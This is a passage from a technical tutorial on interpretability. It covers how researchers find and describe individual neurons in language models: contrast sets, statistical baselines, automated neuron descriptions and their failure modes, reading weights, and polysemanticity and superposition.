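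A probe that needs two neurons is hard to interpret because it can identify animate subjects perfectly even if the model has no animate-subject neuron. Suppose one neuron activates at 1 on animate nouns in any position, another activates at 1 on subjects of any kind, and both are at 0 otherwise. Their sum exceeds 1.5 only on animate subjects, so a probe with k = 2 makes no errors. In a balanced crossed design, the animate-noun neuron alone would have an F1 of 0.67. In a real case of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's sport, for gender and for being alive, and suggest that a model would represent a living female soccer player by combining them.

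Alternatively, the two neurons might divide the class, with one responding to people and the other to animals. Gurnee and colleagues recognized this pattern among neurons for types of athlete when they checked which neurons fired together and found that only one fired for each athlete.

A neuron in the chosen group may not be selective on its own. If one neuron's activation depends on animacy and on how formal the text is, and another's depends only on formality, a probe can subtract the second from the first to isolate animacy. The formality neuron gets a large weight, but its own AUC for animacy is 0.5. A probe may also leave out a selective neuron when another neuron carries the same information. It is therefore worth reporting each selected neuron's individual score as well. Griffiths and Musolesi avoid labels at this stage by selecting neurons for semantic roles from principal components,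 the directions in which activations vary most.

### How many would pass by chance

At a threshold of p = 0.001, a neuron that doesn't respond to animacy has a one in a thousand chance of passing. About 37 of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small would therefore pass even if none of them responded to animacy. If 120 neurons pass, chance could account for about 31 percent of them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of neurons. To keep the risk of even one false positive below 5 percent, each neuron's p-value must be below 0.05 / 36,864, or about 0.0000014. A researcher who plans to retest the selected neurons with new words can accept a looser threshold. If 37 neurons pass the first test by chance, about two of them will also pass a retest at p = 0.05.

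These calculations assume correct p-values, which a researcher won't get by treating sentences with the same noun as independent evidence. It is safer to shuffle the labels among the nouns and count how often a shuffled score matches or exceeds the real one. With five animals and five objects, as in the earlier example, the lowest possible p-value is 1/252, or 0.004, however many sentences contain those nouns. To reach the Bonferroni threshold in a one-sided test, the researcher needs at least 12 nouns of each kind.

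The top-ranked neuron's score will also be too high, because the search favors neurons whose scores are inflated by chance. With 50 independent sentences in each class, the standard error of Cohen's d for an unselective neuron is 0.2. The highest-scoring of 36,864 such neurons should be about four standard errors above zero, at a d of around 0.8, which is conventionally a large effect. The retest score is therefore the one to report.

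### Baselines

A high score can come from something other than what the model has learned about animacy. Different baselines test for different alternatives.

**Shuffling the labels** tests whether the method would find "selective" neurons in any data. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them ungrammatical, split this relabelled set in two, and ran their search on each half. The overlap between the two sets of selected units was 1.03 percent, about what would be expected by chance. With the real labels, the overlap was between 63 and 95 percent, depending on the grammatical phenomenon. This makes it unlikely that the search was just picking units with unusually large or variable activations.

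**Random labels for words** test for memorization. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a classifier could learn the labels only by memorizing the words. Using all 9,984 output units of BERT, their classifier identified parts of speech with 96.0 percent accuracy, 14 points higher than on the arbitrary labels. With only the 400 best units, accuracy was 95.9 percent and the gap grew to 32 points, which means the smaller classifier memorized much less.

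Comparing the top-ranked neurons with a random set of the same size tests whether the ranking matters. For parts of speech, the top 20 percent of BERT's neurons gave 90 percent accuracy, while a random 20 percent gave 28 percent. For a more detailed set of tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbours, the figures were 75 and 71 percent, so nearly any large group of neurons would have looked informative for these tags.

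An untrained model has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Its neurons still respond differently to different words, and with 36,864 of them, some will separate a short list of animals from a short list of objects. If the best neurons in the trained model separate the lists no better, training hasn't produced their apparent selectivity.

**Word embeddings** are the vectors the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The vector for "dog" may already indicate an animal, so a neuron that separates animate from inanimate nouns at the noun itself may add no information. The vector for "hit" is the same in "the dog hit" and "the ball hit", but a classifier that averages the vectors of all the words so far could still tell the two apart. It could not distinguish "Behind the ball, the dog rolled" from "Behind the dog, the ball rolled", because they contain the same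 words. A neuron that separates these sentences at "rolled" must be using word order or grammar.

### What recent searches have found

Most recent searches have looked for grammatical distinctions, and they define both neurons and selectivity in different ways.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, searched Llama 3 8B for neurons linked to the part of speech of the next word. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the prediction, kept those that contributed most often for nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and then tested whether each one favoured some of these categories. They found 5,228 neurons, or 1.1 percent of the model's 458,752. Layer 24 had the most (231) and layer 31 the fewest (84). A classifier using only the 97 neurons found in the last layer predicted the part of speech correctly 91 percent of the time.

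The three main searches are easier to compare side by side:

| Search | Basis for selection | Number selected | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | Contribution to predicting a part of speech | 5,228 neurons | All 32, most in layer 24 |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | Top 1% of units, set in advance | Subject-verb agreement mostly in the last layers |
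| Kong and colleagues | Unusual distribution of values | Top 1% per layer, set in advance | All, with the strongest effects in early layers |

The studies disagree less about layers than they seem to. Saki Norouzi and colleagues took candidates from every layer, which partly guarantees an even spread. They also used the linear part of each gated neuron, whereas Kong and colleagues used the gate, so the two studies measured different quantities in closely related models. The units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues located by layer are entries in the vectors that attention and MLP layers add to the residual stream. These units are not neurons in the sense used here, because many MLP neurons contribute to each entry.

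The study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues comes closest to the two running examples. It covers all 67 phenomena in BLiMP, including tests of animate subjects and the causative alternation in the benchmark's argument-structure group. Units for that group were split between the first and last layers. Phenomena within the group shared only slightly more units with each other than with phenomena outside it, which is little evidence for a common set of units for verbs and their participants. But the study compared acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones, so a unit that reacts to the oddity of "Amanda was respected by some picture" would score well even if it didn't respond to animate subjects in normal sentences.

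The same study found more sharing among types of agreement. Subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun-antecedent agreement shared between 15 and 23 percent of their units. To check that these units responded to grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran another search in which they replaced a noun or verb but left the grammar intact. The units from that search overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent. This is not much lower than the overlap between types of agreement, so some of the shared units may respond to changes of word.

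The number of neurons a model uses for a grammatical task can also change during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of two sizes of Pythia model in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. The models learned agreement early, using a diffuse collection of neurons. The set of components responsible kept shrinking after performance had stabilized, and ended up very small in the larger model. A search of a partly trained model could therefore find many weakly selective neurons where the finished model has a few strongly selective ones.

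Model size may also matter. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", which behave similarly in different models. In larger Pythia models, these neurons fired on more specialized types of document, even though all the models had the same training data. If large models also divide animacy among narrower neurons, the best single neuron would have low recall for animate subjects.

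## Describing a neuron from the text that activates it and from its weights

In the previous section, researchers start with a property, such as animacy, and search for neurons that match it. They can also start with a neuron and find the property it responds to. This helps when a model's categories differ from the ones a linguist would think to test. One documented neuron responds to the moral at the end of a children's story, and no contrast set for animate subjects would have revealed it. As before, the animate-subject and state-change neurons and their numbers are invented.

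### Strong, middling and weak activations

The basic procedure is to run a large corpus through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and sort the tokens by activation. The passages around the highest-ranked tokens are the neuron's top-activating examples. A researcher usually reads ten or twenty of them and writes down what they have in common.

These passages are extreme cases, and a neuron may behave differently at lower strengths. Suppose a neuron has these activations in a large corpus:

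| Activation | Number of tokens | Typical passages |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | 40 | "the puppy yawned", "the kitten hid" |
| 3 to 5 | 9,000 | "the nurse left", "the striker scored" |
| 0.5 to 1 | 200,000 | "the company announced", "the storm hit" |

The strongest examples alone suggest that this neuron responds to pets. The middle range suggests people and animals as subjects, and the weak range suggests agents of any kind, living or not. If the average activations in the three rows are 7.5, 4 and 0.8, the strongest examples account for 0.2 percent of the neuron's total activation and the weakest for 82 percent. The weak activations may still have little effect, because each one adds only a small multiple of the output vector to the residual stream. "Animate subjects" would be a reasonable description of this neuron if it specified moderate activation.

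### The same neuron on different corpora

Top-activating examples also depend on the corpus, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces to summarize a sentence. These numbers are entries in the residual stream, not MLP neurons, but researchers describe both the same way.

The sentences with the highest values for entry 221 had a clear pattern in each of three corpora, but the three patterns had nothing in common. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

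To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top-activating sets for BERT's entries, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Both also found one in 27 of the 33 top-activating sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 entries. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is special.

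Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar vectors, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to share a theme. The corpora also occupy different regions of the vector space, so the theme differs from one corpus to another. Human judgment adds some noise, since one annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets and another recorded 40 patterns in 25.

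They found more stable patterns when they used the whole range of activations. For each entry, they divided the sentences of each corpus into five groups by activation and counted how often a word occurred in each group. For 70 of the 768 entries, the word "she" became steadily more or less frequent across the groups in all four corpora. Such agreement between four corpora would almost never occur by chance.

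### Having a language model write the description

Reading passages by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented an automated method, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored a description of every neuron in GPT-2. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect passages on which the neuron fires strongly, and mark the tokens responsible.
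2. Give them to a language model, called the explainer, which writes a short description.
3. Give only the description and some other passages to a second model, called the simulator, which guesses the neuron's activation at each token, usually from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and around 0 if the guesses are useless.

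Suppose the description is "animals as subjects". For the five words of "The dog chased the ball", the simulator guesses 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, and the real activations on the same scale are 0, 7, 1, 0, 0, so the correlation is 0.99. But the description "animal words" would lead to the same guesses and the same score. Only a sentence like "the ball hit the dog", where the animal is the object, could distinguish the two descriptions.

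The explainer's instructions vary. In one version from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the explainer picks out a few interesting tokens, writes down what the passages share, lists the tokens that the neuron makes more likely, and only then writes the explanation. The marked phrases in that version's sample passages include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", which have different topics but are both idioms.

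Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research laboratory, used a refined version of OpenAI's method to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). They took passages from a million chat conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web text. Because this model's neurons are gated, they described the positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's most negative examples mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones mention the eastern Sierra, the east coast and a time in the US Eastern zone. Describing only the positive examples would miss the contrast between west and east.

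For each sign of each neuron's activation, the explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and the method kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron in the last layer, a description citing mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one citing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron responds to spelling, but it seemed to respond to meaning because words like "stable" contain those fragments. Choi and colleagues found that asking the explainer for step-by-step reasoning lowered the best scores, possibly because it made the candidates less varied.

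The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert, one of the researchers. The comparison favored the automated descriptions, because the explainer tried 25 descriptions per neuron while the expert tried about three, and because the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a larger simulator that had no such training, the automated descriptions still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34, but the drop in both scores shows that they depend heavily on the simulator.

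### Errors that a high score can hide

Transluce's method scores a description on 20 top-activating passages and 5 random ones. OpenAI's original scores used five of each. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain how such samples can miss errors in a description. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description predicts firing on both "2000" and "2001", the top passages will all contain "2000", and five random passages are unlikely to contain "2001". The description can therefore get a perfect score although half of it is wrong.

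The same would happen if a neuron for pets were described as "animals". If one random passage in a hundred mentions a wild animal, there is only a 5 percent chance that any of the five random passages does. If none of them does, and no top passage does either, the score can't reveal the mistake.

Huang and colleagues tested for such mistakes. OpenAI's method had scored the descriptions of about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons, the top 0.6 percent, at 0.8 or higher, and they sampled 300 of these neurons. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a corpus for tokens on which each neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the description.

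On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the text that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions fitted 50 percent of the text on which the neurons fired. (The paper calls these precision and recall. They are the reverse of the earlier measures with those names, because here the description is predicting the neuron.) The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly assigned descriptions. Some of the errors were quite plain:

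| Description | Neuron fired, as predicted | Neuron silent, against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" |
| Color-related words | "violet" and "pink" | "magenta" |
| Reflexive pronouns | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" |
| Verbs of movement or running out | "run to the store" | "managed to evade capture" |

This result is poor partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, although the descriptions came mostly from the strongest activations. Among these 300 neurons, F1 was also almost uncorrelated with the original score (−0.1). But the original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find. The result therefore doesn't imply that a description with a score of 0.8 is no better than one with a score of 0.2.

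Oikarinen and colleagues show with a small example why asking people whether a description fits the top examples is not enough. A neuron fires on pictures of pets, and the test pictures are of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Active pictures that it fits | Fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
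| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Raters who see only active pictures can measure only the first column of percentages, in which "pet" and "animal" tie. The other percentage doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either, and only the correct description gets a perfect value. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that choosing test data by combining top-activating and random passages was unreliable, which supports Huang's criticism. This weakness also affects Transluce's scores, although they remain useful for ranking candidate descriptions of the same neuron.

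The wording of descriptions can also be ambiguous. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a description reads "words related to animals", it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on "leash" or "vet". Another common form names a general class and then "specifically" a narrower one, which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on the rest of the general class. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium. A researcher who keeps to English can instead attach a few test cases, such as that the neuron fires on "the dog fell" but not on "the ball hit the dog" or "leash".

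### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no single short description will be accurate. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, therefore generate five descriptions for each neuron. They take 1,000 passages spread evenly across the top 1 percent of activations, instead of only the highest. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. A large language model then reads the 20 strongest passages in each group and writes a description of the group. If the five descriptions have very different meanings, the neuron gets a high polysemanticity score.

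OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron in layer 47 as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

To check the labels, Kopf and colleagues had another model write new passages for each one and measured how well the neuron's activation separated them from ordinary text. The average AUC was 0.65 across all five labels and 0.85 for the best label of each neuron. When they reassigned labels at random between neurons, the averages fell to 0.52 and 0.65. The labels therefore contain real information, but for a typical label the activation separates the passages only modestly. Choosing the best of five labels also inflates the score, raising it from 0.52 to 0.65 even for randomly reassigned labels. AUC is one of the measures that failed Oikarinen's tests, so it may not detect labels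 that are too broad or too narrow.

A neuron can receive several different labels even if it responds to only one property. PRISM clusters whole passages by their content, so the passages for an animate-subject neuron might form groups about pets, football and court cases. The labels would then name these topics, and the neuron would wrongly look polysemantic. PRISM also ranks passages by their average activation over as many as 512 tokens, which would favour texts with many short clauses, such as dialogue. Transluce instead ranks its passages by their highest single activation. A researcher could check for a common property by testing whether the neuron distinguishes animate from inanimate subjects within each group.

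### Reading the weights

All of these methods depend on a choice of text. A neuron's weights are the same whatever the text, and the output vector is often the easiest part to read. The final matrix, which produces the next-token scores, contains a vector u_t for every token t. If a neuron has activation a_i, its direct contribution to the score of token t is

a_i × (w_out,i · u_t)

ignoring the final rescaling and any effect through later layers. Sorting all tokens by the part in brackets gives a list of what the neuron promotes at one end and what it suppresses at the other.

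Suppose the part in brackets is 0.3 for "wanted" and −0.2 for "evaporated" for the animate-subject neuron. An activation of 5 then raises the score of "wanted" by 1.5 and lowers that of "evaporated" by 1.0. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the probability of "wanted" relative to "evaporated" becomes about 12 times as large. If a gated neuron's activation is negative, the list is reversed and the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom.

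A researcher can read the input vector in a similar way by finding the tokens whose embeddings it most resembles. This works best in the first layer, where the residual stream is still close to the embeddings. In the last layers, the stream mostly represents the model's prediction of the next token, so it makes more sense to compare the input vector with the vectors u_t.

A neuron may promote nothing related to the text that activates it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) describes neurons in OPT, an older family of models, that detect a particular token and then partly remove the information about it from the residual stream. Someone reading only the activating passages might assume that these neurons strengthen that information.

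Gerstner and Schütze compared the vectors of each gated neuron using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the output vector resembles the linear input vector, the neuron strengthens what it detects, which they call enrichment. If the two are roughly opposite, it weakens what it detects, which they call depletion. In all 12 models, the typical cosine between these two vectors was positive in the early and early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. Earlier work on GPT-2, whose neurons are not gated, had found depletion mostly in the earlier layers, so descriptions of neurons in older models may not apply to current ones.

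In Llama-3.2-3B, 25 percent of neurons had an output vector that resembled or opposed at least one of their two input vectors, with a cosine above 0.5 or below -0.5. The proportion rose to about half in layers 7 to 11. Random vectors with this many dimensions would have cosines close to zero. Over 80 percent of these neurons performed conditional enrichment, in which the output vector resembles the linear input vector but the gate responds to something else. The gated "dog" and "vase" neuron from the first section would work this way if its output vector resembled its linear input vector, and would then strengthen the model's representation of living subjects as living and of inanimate subjects as inanimate.

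The gate and the linear input may also test for the same thing in different ways, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two input vectors is positive only in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, whereas it would be positive in half of the plane if both vectors were (1, 0). Double checking therefore makes detection more precise, and perpendicular input vectors don't necessarily represent separate concepts.

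Their case studies in OLMo-7B combine weights with activating passages:

- Neuron 9766 in layer 28 detects and promotes "well". Its highest activation is on "Oh", in a passage that continues with "Oh, well".
- Neuron 10900 in layer 29 promotes "these" when the model is leaning towards words like "nowadays" and "these" is not yet among its likely predictions. This makes sense because of the phrase "these days".
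- Neuron 9634 in layer 31 suppresses "again" when strongly positive. Many of those activations are on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", from which nobody would have guessed that "again" was involved.

Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons partly because their output vectors were easy to read, and all of them are in the last few layers. An animate-subject neuron in a middle layer might write information that only later layers use, so the list of tokens it promotes could look meaningless.

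### Neurons in the Sparse Transformer

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model whose neurons are much easier to describe. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream. At each token, the layer keeps the eight highest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the average neuron is active on only about 0.1 percent of tokens and each one has to specialize.

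To measure how well descriptions fit, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the passages that activated it most. The same model then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Share of passages sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 |
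| Dense model of equal width | 0.667 |
| Dense model with equal prediction loss | 0.605 |

On average, descriptions of the sparse model's neurons led to about 17 correct answers out of 20, compared with 12 for neurons in the dense model that predicts text equally well. The dense model of equal width did only slightly better than the other dense model, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity. Like earlier scores, the sorting test could reward an overly broad description, because it favours passages with strong activations and the passages that don't activate the neuron aren't closely similar to those that do.

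Korznikov and colleagues also published the activating passages and closest tokens for individual neurons. Four of them are shown here, with weak activations at about a tenth of the peak:

| Neuron | Strong activations | Weak activations | Tokens closest to the input vector | Tokens most promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, no. 2286 | "good", "great" | "fun", "Sure" | Good, South, Thank | hiding, mad, bump |
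| Layer 2, no. 3125 | "lesson" in "learned a hard lesson" | "that" in "learned that" | Notes, revival, arlane | day, that, morning |
| Layer 3, no. 3501 | Colon or dash after "something strange" | "that" in "she heard that" | OB, airst, ideos | us, giant, dizz |
| Layer 4, no. 5981 | "sure" in "made sure" | "sure", "check" in "double-check" | uninterrupted, Bomber, Scalia | to, for, with |

Only the layer 0 neuron has an input vector that makes sense as a list of tokens, probably because later layers respond to information that earlier layers have added. Its output vector is hard to interpret, although "good" is among the tokens it suppresses, which would make "good good" slightly less likely. The layer 4 neuron's input tokens seem random, but its output vector strongly promotes "to", the usual next word after "made sure". Korznikov and colleagues describe the layer 2 neuron as detecting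 a moral or lesson, but the tokens it promotes, "day" and "that", are simply common words after "learned a lesson", as in "learned a lesson that day".

Even in this model, the strongest examples can make a neuron look more consistent than it is. The layer 3 neuron fires most strongly just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". It fires at half strength on the "a" in "It's a lion or a bear", which fits if the description is widened to include revealing what something is. One of its weakest activations is on the "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", which has no obvious connection to a surprise. The neuron for "made sure", by contrast, stays close to its description at all activation strengths.

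None of the published descriptions mentions state-change verbs. The closest verb neuron, number 1169 in layer 3, responds to throwing, which is an activity. These descriptions cover about 20 of the model's 40,960 neurons, so a state-change neuron could easily exist among the others. Two of the test prompts also resemble the running examples. The model continues "The cat saw a mouse and started to" with "chase", and it continues a prompt about a frog that "turned into a handsome" with "prince". Sets of 13 and 14 neurons are enough to reproduce at least 95 percent of the probability of these words, but such small sets could consist of neurons for particular words and phrases.

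Neuron 1441 in layer 2 comes closest to an animate-subject neuron. It responds to "She", "He" and "They" at the start of a sentence that introduces a new action or dialogue, as in "She held her pocket tight". It could be responding to animate subjects, to pronouns, or to the beginnings of sentences. A good test would compare its response to the final word in "The dog was in the yard. It" and "The ball was in the yard. It". If the neuron fires only in the dog example, it is responding to animacy. If it fires in neither, the result is less clear, because this model keeps only the eight highest activations in each layer. The test should therefore record activations before the model discards the rest.

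## Why one neuron may respond to several unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that changing the neuron's activation affects the model's behaviour for each of those things. Most studies call a neuron polysemantic after checking only its activations.

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for contrast sets, which test only the properties the researcher thought of. A neuron can separate animate from inanimate subjects perfectly and also fire on something that appears in none of the test sentences. As before, neurons described without a named source are invented examples.

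### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a model has to keep track of three features, an animate subject (A), a change of state (S) and the name of a month (M), but has only two neurons for them. One neuron, n1, could fire for A and M, and the other, n2, for S and M. When two features are present at the same token, the activations add up:

| Features present | n1 | n2 | What a later layer would conclude |
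|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | A |
| S | 0 | 1 | S |
| M | 1 | 1 | M |
| A and M | 2 | 1 | A and M |
| S and M | 1 | 2 | S and M |
| A and S | 1 | 1 | M |

A later layer can compute which features are present. The amount by which n1 exceeds n2 gives A, the amount by which n2 exceeds n1 gives S, and the smaller of the two activations gives M. This works in every row except the last, where an animate subject and a change of state together produce the same activations as a month.

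This arrangement is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). It is worthwhile when the features are rare. If each feature occurs independently at 1 percent of tokens, A and S coincide at only one token in 10,000. A model that used its two neurons for A and S alone would avoid confusion at those tokens, but it would miss every month and so make an error at one token in 100.

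Sharing neurons works less well for features that often occur together, as animate subjects (A) and state changes (S) do at the verb in "the boy broke the vase". If half of all state-change verbs have animate subjects, A and S coincide at one token in 200. Each time, the model makes three errors, because it misses both features and wrongly detects a month. That is 1.5 errors per 100 tokens, whereas a model that ignored months would make only one.

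On any contrast set without months, n1 detects animate subjects perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 and 100 percent precision and recall. Retesting it on new nouns and verbs doesn't reveal that it also responds to months, because the new sentences don't contain months either. But in text where months are as common as animate subjects, about half of its firings are on months.

Neurons that can take negative values, such as gated ones, allow a better arrangement. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with colours. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so two numbers describe three colours. Dark red then has the same position as salmon, which is full red with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. But every mixture of at most two of the three colours has its own position. With A, S and M in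 place of the colours, an animate subject and a state change together no longer look like a month. The confusion now occurs when all three features are equally active, which looks the same as none being active.

Many more features can share neurons in this way. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.018, so they are almost perpendicular. The layer has room for far more than 3,072 such directions, but not for many features to be active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how many active features a simple decoder can identify when d neurons represent n features. If the directions are spread out evenly enough, the decoder can identify nearly any random set of up to roughly d / log n active features, but it is guaranteed to identify every possible set only up to about √d. For 3,072 neurons and ten times as many features, these limits are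 about 300 and 55, ignoring constant factors.

Superposition can also make a feature hard to detect with a linear probe. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share one dimension, one adding 1 and the other subtracting 1. Suppose a gated neuron has an activation of 1 for animate subjects and −1 for months, and each occurs independently at 1 percent of tokens. A decoder that sets negative values to zero explains 99 percent of the variation in whether a token is an animate subject. The best linear decoder, which can only scale and shift the activation, explains 50 percent, even if the features are made rarer. A weak result from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent a property.

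### Explanations without a shortage of neurons

A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things when there are enough neurons for every feature. This can happen if the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. For example, if one neuron responds to animate subjects and another to months, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes an animate subject give activations of 0.71 and 0.71, and a month 0.71 and −0.71. The first neuron now responds equally to both, but the two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back recovers the original activations exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore don't count this as superposition. Their formal definition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

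Rotation is a more natural explanation for entries in the residual stream than for MLP neurons. An MLP layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so rotating the inputs to that function would change what the layer computes.

Polysemanticity can also be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of small models with at least as many dimensions as features. Random starting weights can put several features closest to the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep them there. Such coincidences may not be rare. If 100 features each start out closest to a random one of 3,072 neurons, an average of 1.6 pairs of features will start on the same neuron, even though there are about 30 neurons for every feature.

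Finally, the neuron may respond to one broad property that the researcher hasn't recognized. Suppose a neuron fires on "nurse", "April" and "June". April and June are women's names as well as months, so the neuron may respond to people and their names rather than to both people and months. If so, it should not fire on "October". Other broad properties may be harder to name. Barez and colleagues point out that a network's concepts needn't match any category that people use, and that researchers have hardly explored those that don't.

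Almost any list of words has something in common, so an explanation based on a shared feature is useful only if it predicts how the neuron responds to words outside the list. For example, a neuron that fires on animals, companies and countries as subjects might respond to anything the text describes as wanting something. If so, it should also fire on "committee" in "the committee refused" and on "robot" in "the robot refused".

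Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues see ample evidence of superposition in trained networks, and Barez and colleagues name it as a reason that individual neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Shi and colleagues accept that small artificial models face a trade-off between storing more features and keeping them separate, but say that nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and other causes each contribute in a real trained model.

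Of the two dense models in the Sparse Transformer study, the one with eight times as many neurons had neurons that were only slightly easier to describe. This is some evidence against the explanation that neurons respond to several unrelated things simply because there are too few neurons. But even the wider model may have had more features than neurons, and a neuron can be hard to describe without being polysemantic.

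### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

If a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity, compressing a layer of specialized neurons into a smaller layer should produce it. Korznikov and colleagues tried this with the middle layer of the Sparse Transformer, which has 8,192 neurons. They trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce its outputs from the same inputs. The dense layer did so fairly accurately, with a normalized squared error of 0.078, where zero is perfect.

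To link the two layers, Korznikov and colleagues calculated each sparse neuron's average activity when a given dense neuron was active, then scaled these averages to sum to 1. About 150 sparse neurons made up 80 percent of the total for each dense neuron. In the opposite direction, about 20 dense neurons made up 80 percent of the total for each sparse neuron. These figures fit the eightfold compression, since 20 × 8 is 160, close to 150. Each dense neuron therefore takes in many specialized neurons, each of which is represented in a small part of the dense layer.

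They show one dense neuron, number 310, in detail. The four sparse neurons with the most influence on it have little in common:

| Sparse neuron fires on | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|
| "own" | Parts of the body |
| "they" | Verbs |
| "together" | "again" and "in" |
| "upon" | Expressions of time |

The figure of 150 probably overstates how many unrelated meanings a dense neuron has. Some of the sparse neurons may respond to similar things. Others may be unrelated to the dense neuron's activation, because eight sparse neurons are active at every token and the averages include all of them.

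The weights provide separate evidence. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the input vectors of the sparse neurons, weighted by their shares, and compared the average with the dense neuron's own input vector. They did the same for the output vectors. The cosine was around 0.60 for both, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the neurons. They conclude that a polysemantic neuron's weights are a linear combination of those of the sparse neurons it represents. That is trivially true, because almost any vector with 256 entries is some combination of 8,192 others. The more informative result is that shares based only on activations give an average fairly close to the dense vector, although a cosine of 0.60 means the average accounts for only 36 percent of that vector's squared length.

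Sparse neurons that often fired together also tended to map to the same dense neurons. The distance between their distributions (0 if identical, 1 if they don't overlap) averaged about 0.29 for these pairs and 0.44 for pairs that seldom fired together. The A, S and M example would suggest the opposite, since features that occur together interfere most. One possible reason is that a layer loses little by treating two features as one when they nearly always occur together. The measure may also explain part of the result, because two neurons that fire on the same tokens are compared partly on those tokens.

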